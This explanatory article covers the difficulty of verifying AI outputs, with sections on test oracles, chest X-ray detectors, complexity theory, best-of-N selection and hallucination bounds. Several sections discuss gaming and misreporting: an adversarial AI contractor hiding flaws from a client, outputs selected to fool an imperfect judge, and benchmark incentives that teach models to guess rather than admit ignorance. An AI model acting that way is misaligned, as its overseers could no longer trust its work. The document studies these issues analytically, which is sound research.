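# How hard it is to verify the outputs of narrow, generative and general AI systems

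## What it means to check an AI system's output

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems produce outputs that people act on, such as a yes-or-no finding on a medical image, a page of text, a computer program or a plan. Checking an output means deciding whether it is correct. How hard this is depends a good deal on the kind of system. A narrow system does one task and returns its answer in a fixed form. A generative model produces open-ended text, images or code. A general system can do most kinds of intellectual work, including work beyond the skill of the people who check it.

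An output is correct when it agrees with a stated requirement or with the facts. A specification is a statement of what a correct output must satisfy. Surface quality is whatever a reader can judge without checking correctness, such as fluency, format, a confident tone or, in an image, realism. The fluency and spelling of a medical report, for example, do not show whether it is right about which vein a catheter is in.

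The checker is the person, program or model that judges the output. The checker can make a mistake by passing a wrong output, called a false acceptance, or by failing a correct one, called a false rejection.

### A single output and an average

Developers usually publish how often a system is right across a set of questions. To score it they need ground truth, meaning the answers that they treat as correct. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, give the standard definition. Let μ be the distribution from which the questions come, and let F\* be the function that gives the right answer to each. A model is α-correct if, for a question x drawn from μ and the model's answer y,

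Pr[y = F\*(x)] ≥ α.

A model that is 0.9-correct therefore answers at least 90% of such questions correctly. This figure depends on both the model and μ, so a different mix of questions may give a different figure. The definition also leaves open what counts as a correct answer. A model asked how many prime numbers lie below some large number may be off by one. If only the exact number counts as correct, that answer is as wrong as any other wrong answer, but a user who needs only a rough count can set a tolerance and accept it.

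A system's average accuracy does not show whether any one answer is correct. Amit and colleagues illustrate this with a student, Bob, who asks a language model an algebra question and gets the answer 42. Bob knows that the model scores 90% on algebra benchmarks. If his question resembles the benchmark questions, he can assume a 90% chance that 42 is correct. If it is harder than most of them, the chance is lower, but he cannot tell by how much. Unlike the benchmark's makers, Bob has no answer key, which is normal for anyone who consults a system because they do not know the answer. An average can help a hospital choose between two products, but a doctor treating a patient needs to know whether one particular output is correct.

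### The test oracle problem

Software testers faced this difficulty long before language models existed. A test has an input, a program, the program's output and an oracle, which is any source for judging whether the output is correct. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) gives the example of a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. A tester runs it on 1900 and it returns "false". The oracle is the calendar rule that years divisible by 4 are leap years, except for centuries, which must also be divisible by 400. So 1900 was not a leap year, and the output is correct.

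Most programs come with no rule for deciding whether their output is correct, a difficulty called the test oracle problem. For example, an engineer writes a program to predict the load on a new bridge because nobody knows the load, so the engineer may have nothing to compare the program's answer with.

*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, the standard survey of the subject by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term "test oracle" to William Howden's work of 1978. In its theory, a perfect oracle G, the ground truth, always gives the right answer, but nobody can have one except in trivial cases. A real oracle D is sound if it never accepts a wrong output (D accepts ⇒ G accepts) and complete if it never rejects a right one (G accepts ⇒ D accepts). Neither property is useful alone, since an oracle that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. Barr and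 colleagues note that a test oracle cannot, in general, be both.

The ground truth that people use to score AI systems is a record that somebody made, and it can be wrong.

Testers rely on partial oracles, which catch some errors but not all. One is an assertion, a condition that every correct output must meet. For example, any year that the function classifies as a leap year must be divisible by 4. A faulty function that classified 1900 as a leap year would pass this test, because 1900 is divisible by 4. Another method runs two programs that should agree and flags any difference, but it misses mistakes that both programs share. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* therefore treats an oracle as a heuristic, which helps a tester decide whether an output is correct but sometimes misleads.

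Language models now write test oracles and also serve as oracles themselves. Mughal and Bilal reviewed 83 studies of the practice and asked what evidence a tester could cite to defend a verdict. In just over half of the studies, the verdict did not rest on a specification. Some of these oracles treat the program's current behaviour as correct, so they catch later changes but accept existing bugs. Others rely on what the model learned in training, which leaves the tester with no document to cite if someone disputes the verdict. Mughal and Bilal rank these sources by how defensible they are, but their ranking is a conceptual argument and does not measure which oracles make more errors.

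Language models are even harder to test because their outputs are open-ended, several different answers may be acceptable, small changes of context alter the result, and the same question can get different answers on different days. Terragni (2026) points out in *From Untestable to Testable* that people hired to label the outputs may disagree about what is correct. Terragni favours metamorphic testing, a technique from 1998 that checks whether outputs change as they should when inputs change. For example, a number and its negative must have the same square, so a tester can compare a program's results for both without knowing the square itself. Likewise, a paraphrased question should get the same answer as the original.

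Terragni's group used 36 such relations to run about 560,000 tests on three language models. On average, 18% of the tests failed. The group checked 937 of the failures by hand and found that about 62% were real faults. The rest were false alarms, for instance because the paraphrase had changed the meaning. The method also misses errors when a model gives the same wrong answer to both versions of a question.

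### One chest X-ray, three kinds of system

Suppose a young, otherwise healthy patient comes to an emergency department with sudden chest pain. A radiographer takes a chest X-ray to check for a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in which air gets between the lung and the chest wall.

A narrow system that reads chest X-rays might return "collapsed lung: yes". That answer is either right or wrong, because there either is or isn't air around the lung. A computed tomography (CT) scan, which images the chest in slices, can nearly always settle the question the same day. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca, 2026) calls CT the gold standard and lists its drawbacks as radiation, expense, a longer stay for the patient and a more crowded department. Because of these drawbacks, nobody scans every patient to check every X-ray.

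A research team can establish the correct answers for a sample of cases. Nakamura, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, tested a commercial detector at the University of Tokyo Hospital on emergency and intensive-care patients lying on their backs. They paired each X-ray with a CT scan taken within six hours; for patients with a pneumothorax, the median gap was 52 minutes. Two specialists read the images separately and settled their disagreements by discussion. The team excluded 22 sides of chests where a doctor had inserted a drain between the two images, since the drain would have changed the answer. This ground truth took care to construct, and it still relies on the assumption that the air pocket stayed the same size between the two images.

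Of 114 sides with a collapse, the software flagged 76. It also flagged 19 of the 340 sides without one. In this sample, then, a "yes" was right in 76 cases out of 95, or 80%, and a "no" was wrong in 38 out of 359, or about 11%. The averages conceal a large difference by size. After statistical adjustment the software found 97.4% of large collapses and 44.9% of small ones, so the value of a "no" depends on which kind the doctor fears. (Validation studies of this sort have a large literature of their own.)

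Suppose a generative model writes a radiology report with a dozen claims. Most of the claims are individually true or false, but there is no single correct report, because two good radiologists will word the same findings differently and leave out different minor details. A CT scan can settle some of the claims, but others, such as whether the vessels look mildly congested, depend on expert judgment.

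Experts can disagree about whether an AI system's output contains an error. In *Closing the Performance Gap Between AI and Radiologists in Chest X-Ray Reporting*, Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists review reports on 600 X-rays. Some reports were written by radiologists and others by MAIRA-X, a model built by Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic. Three reviewers saw each report without knowing its origin. Over 80% of the errors and omissions they flagged were flagged by only one of the three. In one case, MAIRA-X reported that the tip of a catheter was in the large vein above the heart. One radiologist changed the location to a neighbouring vein, a second saw the catheter looping up towards the neck, and the third left the report unchanged. A later scan might settle where that catheter was, but no later event will settle many of the less clear-cut findings, and the best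 check available for those is a panel of experts.

Checks also take more work. To confirm that the right lung is clear, a radiologist has to look at the right lung, which is most of the work of writing the sentence. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026), a blog post that sorts tasks by how much work they take to check, makes a similar point about translation, where being sure of the result more or less requires translating the passage. Reports can also leave something out, which a yes-or-no answer cannot. Reviewers found at least one omission in 12.7% of the MAIRA-X reports and in 8.0% of the radiologists' own. To find omissions, the checker has to read the image afresh, because going through the report line by line will not reveal what is missing.

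**A general system proposes a course of treatment and defends it.** It might recommend only observing a patient with a large lung collapse, and argue the case well. The specification is incomplete, because "the best treatment for this patient" does not state how to weigh a quick recovery against the risk of a relapse or the discomfort of a chest tube. Professional bodies also differ. According to *Chest Tube Drainage Versus Conservative Management as the Initial Treatment*, a systematic review, the American College of Chest Physicians recommends a drain for a large collapse in an otherwise healthy person, while the British Thoracic Society allows observation if the patient has no symptoms.

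Randomised trials give the strongest evidence on such a question, but they are slow. In *Conservative versus Interventional Treatment for Spontaneous Pneumothorax*, Brown and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 316 patients with a collapsed lung to immediate treatment or watchful waiting. The main outcome was re-expansion of the lung within eight weeks, and the patients were followed for twelve months. The lung re-expanded in 98.5% of the treated group and 94.4% of the watched group, according to JournalFeed's summary of the trial, *Spontaneous Pneumothorax*. But 16.8% of the treated group had another collapse within a year, against 8.8% of the watched group, so which policy did better depends on which outcome one cares about.

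It also depends on how one counts missing patients. Schmit, a hospital physician who reviewed the trial, reports that if they count as failures, the re-expansion rates are 93.5% and 82.5%. That gap of 11 percentage points exceeds the maximum of 9 that the trial's design allowed for the two policies to count as equivalent.

All of this again concerns averages. Doctors treating the one patient in the emergency department will see only the result of the treatment they choose. A good recovery doesn't show that the advice was right, since most patients recover with either treatment. The checker can only judge the argument for the advice, which can be persuasive even if the advice is wrong.

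### Why longer outputs are harder

Part of the difference between the one-word answer and the report is plain arithmetic. If each claim in a report has probability p of being right, and the claims are independent of one another, then all n claims are right with probability pⁿ. For p = 98%:

- 1 claim: 98%
- 12 claims: 78%
- 20 claims: 67%
- 100 claims: 13%

A model that gets 98% of individual claims right will make at least one error in about a third of its twenty-claim reports. To have a 95% chance of producing such a report without errors, it would need to get about 99.7% of claims right.

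The claims in a real report are not independent. A model that mistakes a fold of skin for the edge of a lung may make several wrong statements as a result, and when errors cluster in this way, more reports have no errors. However the errors are distributed, the chance that all twenty claims are right must lie between 60% (no two errors ever share a report) and 98% (they always occur together), so the figure of 67% is only a reasonable guide.

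In the MAIRA-X study, for example, reviewers found 97.4% of the model's sentences free of error but only 79.4% of its reports fit to use without a change. For the radiologists' own reports, the figures were 97.7% and 84.5%. The model trailed the radiologists by 0.3 percentage points on sentences but by about 5 points on whole reports. Omissions account for part of this increase, because a report with a missing sentence may need a change even if every sentence in it is correct.

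### How many wrong outputs survive a check

Checkers miss things, so some accepted outputs are wrong. Three quantities determine how many. Let e be the system's error rate, d the share of errors that the checker catches, and f the false rejection rate, meaning the share of correct outputs that the checker fails. The share of accepted outputs that are wrong is then

e(1 − d) / [e(1 − d) + (1 − e)(1 − f)].

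The top line counts wrong outputs that get through. The bottom line adds the correct outputs that get through as well.

If e = 10%, d = 60% and f = 5%, then 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and the checker catches 60 of them and passes 40. It also fails 45 of the 900 correct outputs and passes 855. The user receives 895 outputs, of which 40, or about 4.5%, are wrong, compared with 10% without a check. If the checker caught only 40% of errors, the user would receive 915 outputs, of which 60, or about 6.6%, would be wrong.

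False rejections barely change this result, but they add work. The better checker rejects 105 outputs, 45 of which are fine. The weaker one rejects 85, more than half of which are fine.

Medicine has long used the same quantity under the name "false omission rate", the share of patients declared clear who have the disease. *Evaluation of the clinical performance of an AI-based application* reports it for chest X-ray software in a group of patients of whom 2.0% had a collapsed lung. At one setting, the software found 70% of the collapses and correctly cleared 95% of the other patients. With e = 2%, d = 70% and f = 5%, the formula gives 0.6%, in line with the study's rounded 1%. The rate is this low, even though the software missed three collapses in ten, because collapses were rare. If a quarter of the patients had had one, about 9.5% of the same software's "clear" verdicts would have been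 wrong. A low error rate among accepted outputs may therefore be due more to the system that produced them than to the check.

The formula simplifies by treating d, the share of errors caught, as a fixed property of the checker. Checkers catch glaring errors more readily than plausible ones, so if a developer improves a model by removing the glaring errors first, d falls along with the error rate e. Suppose that e halves from 10% to 5% while d drops from 60% to 20%, with f still at 5%. About 4.2% of accepted outputs are then wrong, against 4.5% before, so the user is scarcely better off. Detecting this requires ground truth for a sample of outputs, including those that the checker passed. A hospital can get that from a scanner for the collapsed lung, but there is no equivalent for the treatment advice, so e and d remain guesses there.

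## Is checking easier than producing? What the theory shows

A radiologist who checks a chest X-ray report has to do most of the work of writing one. Other tasks take much less work to check than to do. A hard sudoku may take an hour to solve, but anyone can confirm a finished grid in a minute by checking its rows, columns and boxes. Theorists have studied this difference since the early 1970s and can say fairly precisely for which tasks it holds.

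### Problems with a cheap check

Theorists count a problem as easy if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than a fixed power of its size n, such as n² or n³. The class P contains the easy yes-or-no problems. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a certificate, which is evidence that is easy to check in the same sense. For a sudoku, the question is whether the puzzle has a solution, and the certificate is a filled-in grid.

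Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker who can solve the problem does not need the certificate. A problem may also turn out to be easier than it looked. MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021) gives the example of testing whether a number is prime, which mathematicians have known to be in NP since the mid-1970s. In 2002, three computer scientists in Kanpur showed that it is also in P.

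As of late November 2026, nobody had proved that any problem in NP lies outside P, according to Axios' *AI’s assault on the impossible* (2026). Even for puzzles like sudoku, it is therefore a conjecture that finding a solution is fundamentally harder than checking one. Most specialists believe it, and the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson put his confidence at 96% that month. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), he explains that he had lowered it from 97% to 95% after OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that certain NP problems take a number of steps exponential in their size. He raised it a point when both companies proved an algebraic conjecture related to P ≠ NP. The refutation means the gap between finding and checking is smaller for those problems than most theorists had assumed, though it may still be very large.

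*Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) points out that an unreliable system can still be useful when its outputs are easy to check. Suppose a model proposes y = sin x as a solution to the differential equation y″ = −y. The user differentiates twice, gets −sin x, and knows that the answer is right, however the model arrived at it. If the model solves such equations only one time in twenty and its attempts are independent, a user who checks every proposal this way will need twenty attempts on average to get a solution and will accept no wrong ones.

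A check can be fast without being certain. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying two n × n matrices A and B by the textbook method takes n³ multiplications. In the 1970s the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a quick way to test whether a third matrix C is their product. The checker picks a random column r of zeros and ones, multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times r. The test multiplies a matrix by a column three times, each taking about n² multiplications.

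Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose a system returns 51 in place of 50. The checker has four possible choices of r:

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | pass |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | pass |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | fail |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | fail |

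Half of the choices of r expose the error, and for larger matrices at least half always do. Each wrong entry of C is multiplied by an entry of r. Switching that entry of r from 0 to 1 shifts the difference between the two sides by the size of the error, so the two sides can agree for at most one of the two values. A wrong product therefore passes one round with probability at most 1/2, and twenty independent rounds with probability at most 1/2²⁰, which is less than one in a million. The check never rejects a correct product.

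This guarantee is much stronger than a benchmark average. The chance comes from the checker's coin tosses, so the one-in-a-million figure applies to every wrong product, even one chosen to deceive, provided that whoever chose it could not predict the tosses. For n = 1,000, the textbook method takes a billion multiplications, while twenty rounds of the test take about 60 million. The number of operations in the test grows as n², but it is less settled whether the number needed for multiplication must always grow faster than that. In November 2026 OpenAI published a paper arguing that no exact method built from the four arithmetic operations can bring the exponent below 2.25. The computer-checked version of the proof covers only methods that never divide, according to the Russian-language report *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026). Kasanmascheff,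 in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, mentions a competing claim by the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun that the best possible exponent is 2. If that is right, the test could have little advantage on very large matrices.

### Programs that no checker can settle

For problems in NP, only a "yes" answer is guaranteed to have a short certificate. Confirming that a puzzle has no solution may require ruling out every possible grid, and nobody knows a short certificate that works in general. Many requirements on AI outputs have this negative form, such as that a radiology report omits no findings or that a program has no security holes.

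Other questions are beyond any computer, however long it runs. The best known is the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever finish on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program. If a program H always gave the right answer, somebody could write a program D that takes the text of any program, uses H to find out whether that program halts when it gets its own text as input, and then does the opposite. D would run forever if H outputs "halts", and stop if H outputs "runs forever". When D is given its own text, H's output about D is therefore wrong in either case, so H cannot exist.

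Rice's theorem (1953) extends this result to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) mentions a case close to everyday checking, deciding whether a program written to recognise prime numbers does so correctly. No general method can do this for every program. This is one reason why, as Barr and colleagues noted, a test oracle cannot in general be both sound and complete.

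These theorems are about a single method that has to work for all programs, and individual programs may still be easy to settle. For example, a reader can see from the text of a program with no loops or recursive calls that it always halts. A checker can avoid accepting any wrong program by rejecting every program it cannot prove correct, but it will then reject some correct ones too. How often that happens depends on who writes the programs and how plainly they write them.

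### The dispute over delegated work

AI safety researchers have argued online about what this implies for people who hand work to AI systems. The dispute began with an objection to the slogan that verification is easier than generation. People get the slogan from NP problems, but theorists put a problem in NP because its solutions are easy to check, so it follows only that checking is easier than producing where checking is easy. As a counterexample, the objector noted that anyone can write a program that halts, but no method can decide for every program whether it halts.

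Critics found the comparison unfair, because the writer picks one convenient program while the checker has to handle any program. A client who hands out work is in a better position than that checker, because if the client can't tell whether a contractor's program halts, they can send it back and ask for a plainer one. One critic compared this to ordering a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Nobody can be sure that a pile of 6.0000001 inches is tall enough, but the client can ask for a taller one.

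The client can also ask for evidence. Multiplying two large primes is quick, but confirming that the result is a product of exactly two primes is laborious for someone who has only the result. If the maker hands over the two primes, checking is quick too. One commenter pointed out that, if the checker may use any valid method of proof, checking the answer to a yes-or-no question never needs to take more work than finding it, because at worst the checker can ignore the proof and work out the answer from scratch.

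The objector replied that the critics had assumed an honest contractor. Sending back unclear work protects a client from a careless contractor, but not from one who searches for faulty work that looks clear. The client then has to guard against every possible trick, because the contractor needs only one that works. Reviewing a scientific paper seems easier than writing it because nobody expects the reviewer to find every mistake, just as nobody expects an auditor to find every fraud. Writing secure software is also easier than establishing that a stranger's software is secure.

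The critics accepted the point about software, but argued that a flaw that is hard to find is usually easy to confirm once somebody has pointed it out. A second AI system could do the searching, a proposal that researchers have tested by having models debate each other. One critic had looked at entries to a contest in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and reported that lay readers recognise the tricks quite quickly when shown where to look. However, confirming each reported flaw does not show that there are no others. And if people could not recognise some flaws even when they were pointed out, they would seldom learn of them, so the lack of known examples is weak evidence that such flaws do not exist. The critics answered that one can at least look for flaws that take an expert ten or a hundred hours to confirm, and that in software a successful attack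 proves that the flaw is real.

The theorems do not resolve the dispute between the two sides, which is about which outputs a client will receive. Checking is easier than producing when the client can insist on evidence in a checkable form and can do without any output that lacks it. A doctor weighing advice about a chest tube cannot insist on such evidence, because no argument for the advice amounts to a certificate. If the producer may be adversarial, the client also has to allow for the worst output that could pass the check, which may be much worse than the average one.

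### Training and selecting against a check

Developers also use checks to train AI systems, rewarding a model whenever its output passes. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train an AI system to do it, and that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to check. He counts a task as easy to check only if people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, and a computer can run many checks at once. The result must also track true quality closely and rank solutions, rather than just pass or fail them.

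Wei gives examples of tasks that are no easier to check than to do. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it, and testing a new diet takes years, though proposing it takes one sentence. Preparation, such as writing an answer key or a good set of software tests, can often make checking easier. This moves the work to the person who prepares, and the check can be no better than the preparation.

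The claim, which Wei calls a law, is an empirical generalisation and a forecast. Wei does not derive it from anything more basic or give units for "proportional". The main evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to check and that AI systems have solved most of them. But Wei notes that hard-to-check benchmarks would be unlikely to become popular, so this sample contains few tasks that could count against the law. Progress in mathematics has fitted the forecast well. In November 2026 alone, AI systems proved several conjectures that had been open for decades, and Aaronson describes machine-checkable versions of such proofs as standard by then. These results do not show how much of the progress came from easy checking and how much from the effort that companies put into mathematics.

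An easy check may cover only part of what people want. Wei suggests that a layperson can quickly tell whether a website like Instagram works. But a layperson can only tell whether photographs load, not whether the site leaks passwords. Training against such a check would improve what the layperson sees and might leave the rest unchanged.

The loss from an imperfect checker is easiest to calculate for best-of-N selection, in which a model produces N outputs and a checker keeps the one with the highest score. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, give each output a true quality G and a checker's score P, both measured in standard deviations from the average. Let ρ be the correlation between the two. If i\* is the output with the highest score, then

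E[G of i\*] = ρ × E[highest P among the N].

The expected gain from an imperfect checker is ρ times the gain from a perfect one, which has ρ = 1. To prove this, we split each output's quality G into a part predicted by the score P and a remainder unrelated to the score: G = ρP + √(1 − ρ²)·Z. The checker chooses by P alone, so its choice carries no information about Z. The remainder therefore averages zero for the chosen output, leaving only ρP.

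Expected gains, in standard deviations of true quality, are:

| Outputs produced | Perfect checker | Checker with ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 |

Producing more outputs is an inefficient way to make up for a weak checker. A checker with ρ = 0.5 needs nearly 600 outputs to match what a perfect checker gets from 10.

The formula assumes that the outputs are independent and that quality and score follow a bell-shaped (jointly Gaussian) distribution. The second assumption matters a lot because it treats the checker's mistakes as random noise. Under the formula, selecting from more outputs always helps a little as long as ρ is positive. But real checkers can have systematic blind spots, in which case generating more outputs also produces more that score highly because of them.

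Reddy M and Karmakar saw this happen in an artificial task in which short programs had to reproduce a set of eight results. One checker ran each program and counted the matches. The other had learned to predict the count from the program's length and which instructions it contained. With 2,048 candidates, the programs chosen by the first checker matched 83% of the results on average. Those chosen by the second matched 10%, barely more than the 8% for a program picked at random. The second checker's choices had been better with around 512 candidates, even though its scores kept rising as the number of candidates grew.

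The formula also had smaller failures. In a richer version of the task, a learned checker with ρ of about 0.5 achieved only 32% of the perfect checker's gain at 4,096 candidates. Language models that scored real code had a ρ of only about 0.12 but achieved 74% of the perfect checker's gain at 32 candidates, because they identified the best outputs well even though their scores fitted quality poorly overall. Selection depends only on the order of the scores, so Reddy M and Karmakar replaced ρ with a measure based on ranks, which predicted the language models' results with a median error of about 4%.

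Their experiments also bear on the dispute about adversarial producers. Telling a language model to write code that would fool the judge did not raise the scores, but picking the highest-scoring outputs from honest attempts produced large gaps between score and true quality. A client who asks for many versions and keeps the most convincing can therefore end up with work that looks better than it is, even if no one tried to deceive them.

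### From generating text to answering yes or no

If a model can write true statements about a subject, it seems it should also be able to recognise them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for base models. These models have learned to imitate a large body of text but have not yet been through post-training, in which human ratings or automatic rewards guide the model.

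In this analysis, each plausible string is either valid (in the set V) or an error (in the set E), and the training text contains only valid strings. A base model assigns a probability to every string, and its error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to errors. Hallucinations, meaning plausible false statements, are one kind of error.

Next they define a yes-or-no task called Is-It-Valid. Half of its test items come from the training distribution, so the right answer is "valid". The other half are errors picked uniformly at random. Any base model can do this task if one uses its probabilities as a score: call a string valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and call it an error otherwise. The share of items that this classifier gets wrong is err_iiv. The theorem is

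err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The term δ measures miscalibration, which is the difference between how often the model produces strings above the threshold and how often such strings occur in the training distribution.

The bound follows from counting the classifier's mistakes. Because the test is half valid strings and half errors, 2·err_iiv is the share of errors the classifier accepts plus the share of valid strings it rejects. Each error it accepts has a probability above the threshold of 1/|E| under the model, so if it accepts 5% of all errors, the model produces those errors at least 5% of the time. If it rejects 30% of valid strings, a calibrated model must produce strings below the threshold 30% of the time. Valid strings below the threshold can make up at most |V|/|E| of the model's output, since each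 has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest of that 30% must be errors.

Suppose, for example, that a model has to state the birthday of someone whose birthday never appeared in the training text, and it gives each of the 365 dates equal probability. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. Each date's probability, 1/365, is just below that, so the classifier labels every date an error. It misclassifies only the true date, which makes err_iiv 1/2. If "I don't know" counts as a second valid reply, the bound gives an error rate of at least 1 − 2/364, or about 99.5%. The actual rate is 364/365, or about 99.7%.

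The same model could avoid every error by always replying "I don't know", but if the training text always states a date, the model would imitate that text poorly. Its δ would be 1, and the bound would no longer guarantee any errors. Kalai and colleagues show why ordinary pretraining tends to keep δ small. If δ were large, scaling some of the model's probabilities up or down would improve the imitation, and training adjusts the model to make such improvements.

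They then estimate how many facts of this kind a model should get wrong, using Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species seen only once, the chance that the next sighting is of a new species is about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. The errors need not be about the people whose birthdays appear once, since those birthdays are used to estimate how many others never appear.

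The exact theorem subtracts a few corrections, including (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With a million examples, this correction is about 12 percentage points, so a 20% share of single appearances implies a minimum error rate of less than 8%. With 100 million examples, the correction shrinks to 1.5 points and the minimum rises to about 18%. Both figures assume that the model is calibrated. The theorem also assumes that the facts follow no pattern, so one person's birthday can't be worked out from another's.

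The bound does not show that every language model must hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could answer some questions from a database and a calculator, reply "I don't know" to everything else, and never be wrong. Post-training can also make a model less calibrated, which weakens the bound. They attribute the hallucinations that persist after post-training to incentives. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, so a model tuned for such scores learns to guess. When they asked the chat model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

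The theorem matters for checking mainly because it connects generative models to narrow ones. The Is-It-Valid task has a fixed yes-or-no answer, like detecting a collapsed lung, and the familiar causes of error in such tasks also cause errors in generated text. The necessary information may be missing, as with birthdays. The model may be badly suited to the task. Kalai and colleagues explain DeepSeek-V3's failure to count the letter D in "DEEPSEEK" this way, since a later model that spelled the word out got it right. The questions may also differ from those in the training data.

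The theorem compares producing and recognising text with the same knowledge, because its classifier has only the model's own probabilities to go on. It therefore does not show that checking generated text is always easier than generating it. A clerk with a birth register can check a date in a minute, but a reader without one may be no better able to check it than the model. Researchers have to measure how well actual models recognise answers that they cannot produce.

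Another line of theory seems to reach the opposite conclusion. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) describes a model in which an algorithm sees more and more examples from an unknown language, meaning an infinite set of valid strings. Earlier work proved that, for many collections of candidate languages, no algorithm can reliably identify the right one. But Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved in 2024 that if the candidate languages can be listed one by one, an algorithm can always reach a point after which every new string it produces is valid.

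The two results are compatible because they involve different requirements for the generator. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm may restrict itself to strings that are safely within the language, and in some cases it produces a vanishing fraction of the valid ones. Kalai and colleagues' base model has to reproduce the whole range of its training text, including rarely mentioned birthdays. The algorithm is like the contractor who may choose which halting program to write. Producing valid output is much easier when the generator can choose an easy case than when it has to answer whatever question it is given.

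### Systems that never make a false claim

A system that may reply "I don't know" can avoid all errors, but this does not show how many questions it can answer. In a paper for the 2026 Symposium on Foundations of Responsible Computing (FORC), Panigrahy and Sharan proved that no system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at once. They call a system accurate if it never makes a false claim, although it may abstain. It is trusted by a group of people if they assume that it is accurate. It is human-level if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has at least some chance of solving that problem too.

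The proof adapts Turing's argument. Let A be an AI system that judges whether programs always halt. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program G whose input is a program P and a record of a run of A. G first checks that the record is a genuine run of A on P. If the record ends in any verdict other than "always halts", G stops. If it ends in "always halts", G runs P on the same input and returns a different result from P's.

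If A is accurate, G always halts, because it runs P only when A has found that P halts. This gives anyone who trusts A a short proof that G halts. But A can never find that G halts. If it did, we could give G its own text together with the record of A's verdict. G would then run itself on that same input and have to return a result different from its own, which is impossible. A must therefore abstain, even though anyone who trusts A can answer the question.

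The human advantage here comes entirely from the assumption that A is accurate. If that assumption is wrong, the proof fails. Panigrahy and Sharan note that people may trust a system on incomplete evidence. The theorem does not show that human reasoning is better than a machine's in general.

The result extends to planning and to checking whether a program ever enters a harmful state. A version of it also holds without requiring perfect accuracy. Suppose a system either estimates the probability that a program will halt or abstains, its estimates are always within 0.25 of the true probability, and the system itself always finishes. It will still abstain on some program that provably halts with a probability of at least 99%. Retraining the system to handle that program does not remove the problem, because the same construction then yields another program on which the retrained system abstains.

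All of these examples are programs built around the system under test, and few users will encounter one. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that an accurate system might still solve a vast number of useful problems. Their theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every case, but it gives no estimate of how often a system would have to abstain on ordinary work.

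## Validation studies of narrow systems

A validation study runs a system on cases with recorded answers and counts how often its outputs match them. The method suits narrow systems best. A detector that returns only "yes" or "no" leaves nothing to interpret, so a computer can compare thousands of outputs with the records. Because the detector does the same task every time, its results on past cases are good evidence of how it will perform on similar new ones. When such a study misleads, it is often because of errors in the recorded answers or differences between the past and new cases.

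### Counting errors

Epic Systems, a large US supplier of hospital software, offers a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, every 15 minutes. In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* compared the model's alarms with the records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The counts fit into a confusion matrix, which sets what the system reported against what was true:

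| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

Sensitivity is the share of real cases for which the system raises an alarm, here 843 of 2,552, or 33%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition for whom it raises no alarm, here 83%. A doctor who receives an alarm mainly wants to know the share of alarms that are correct, here 843 of 6,971, or 12%. Overall accuracy is of little use here because a system that never raised an alarm would have been right about 93% of the stays, compared with about 80% for the model.

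The share of alarms that are right depends on how common the condition is. If s is the sensitivity, c the specificity and p the share of patients with the condition, it equals

sp / [sp + (1 − c)(1 − p)].

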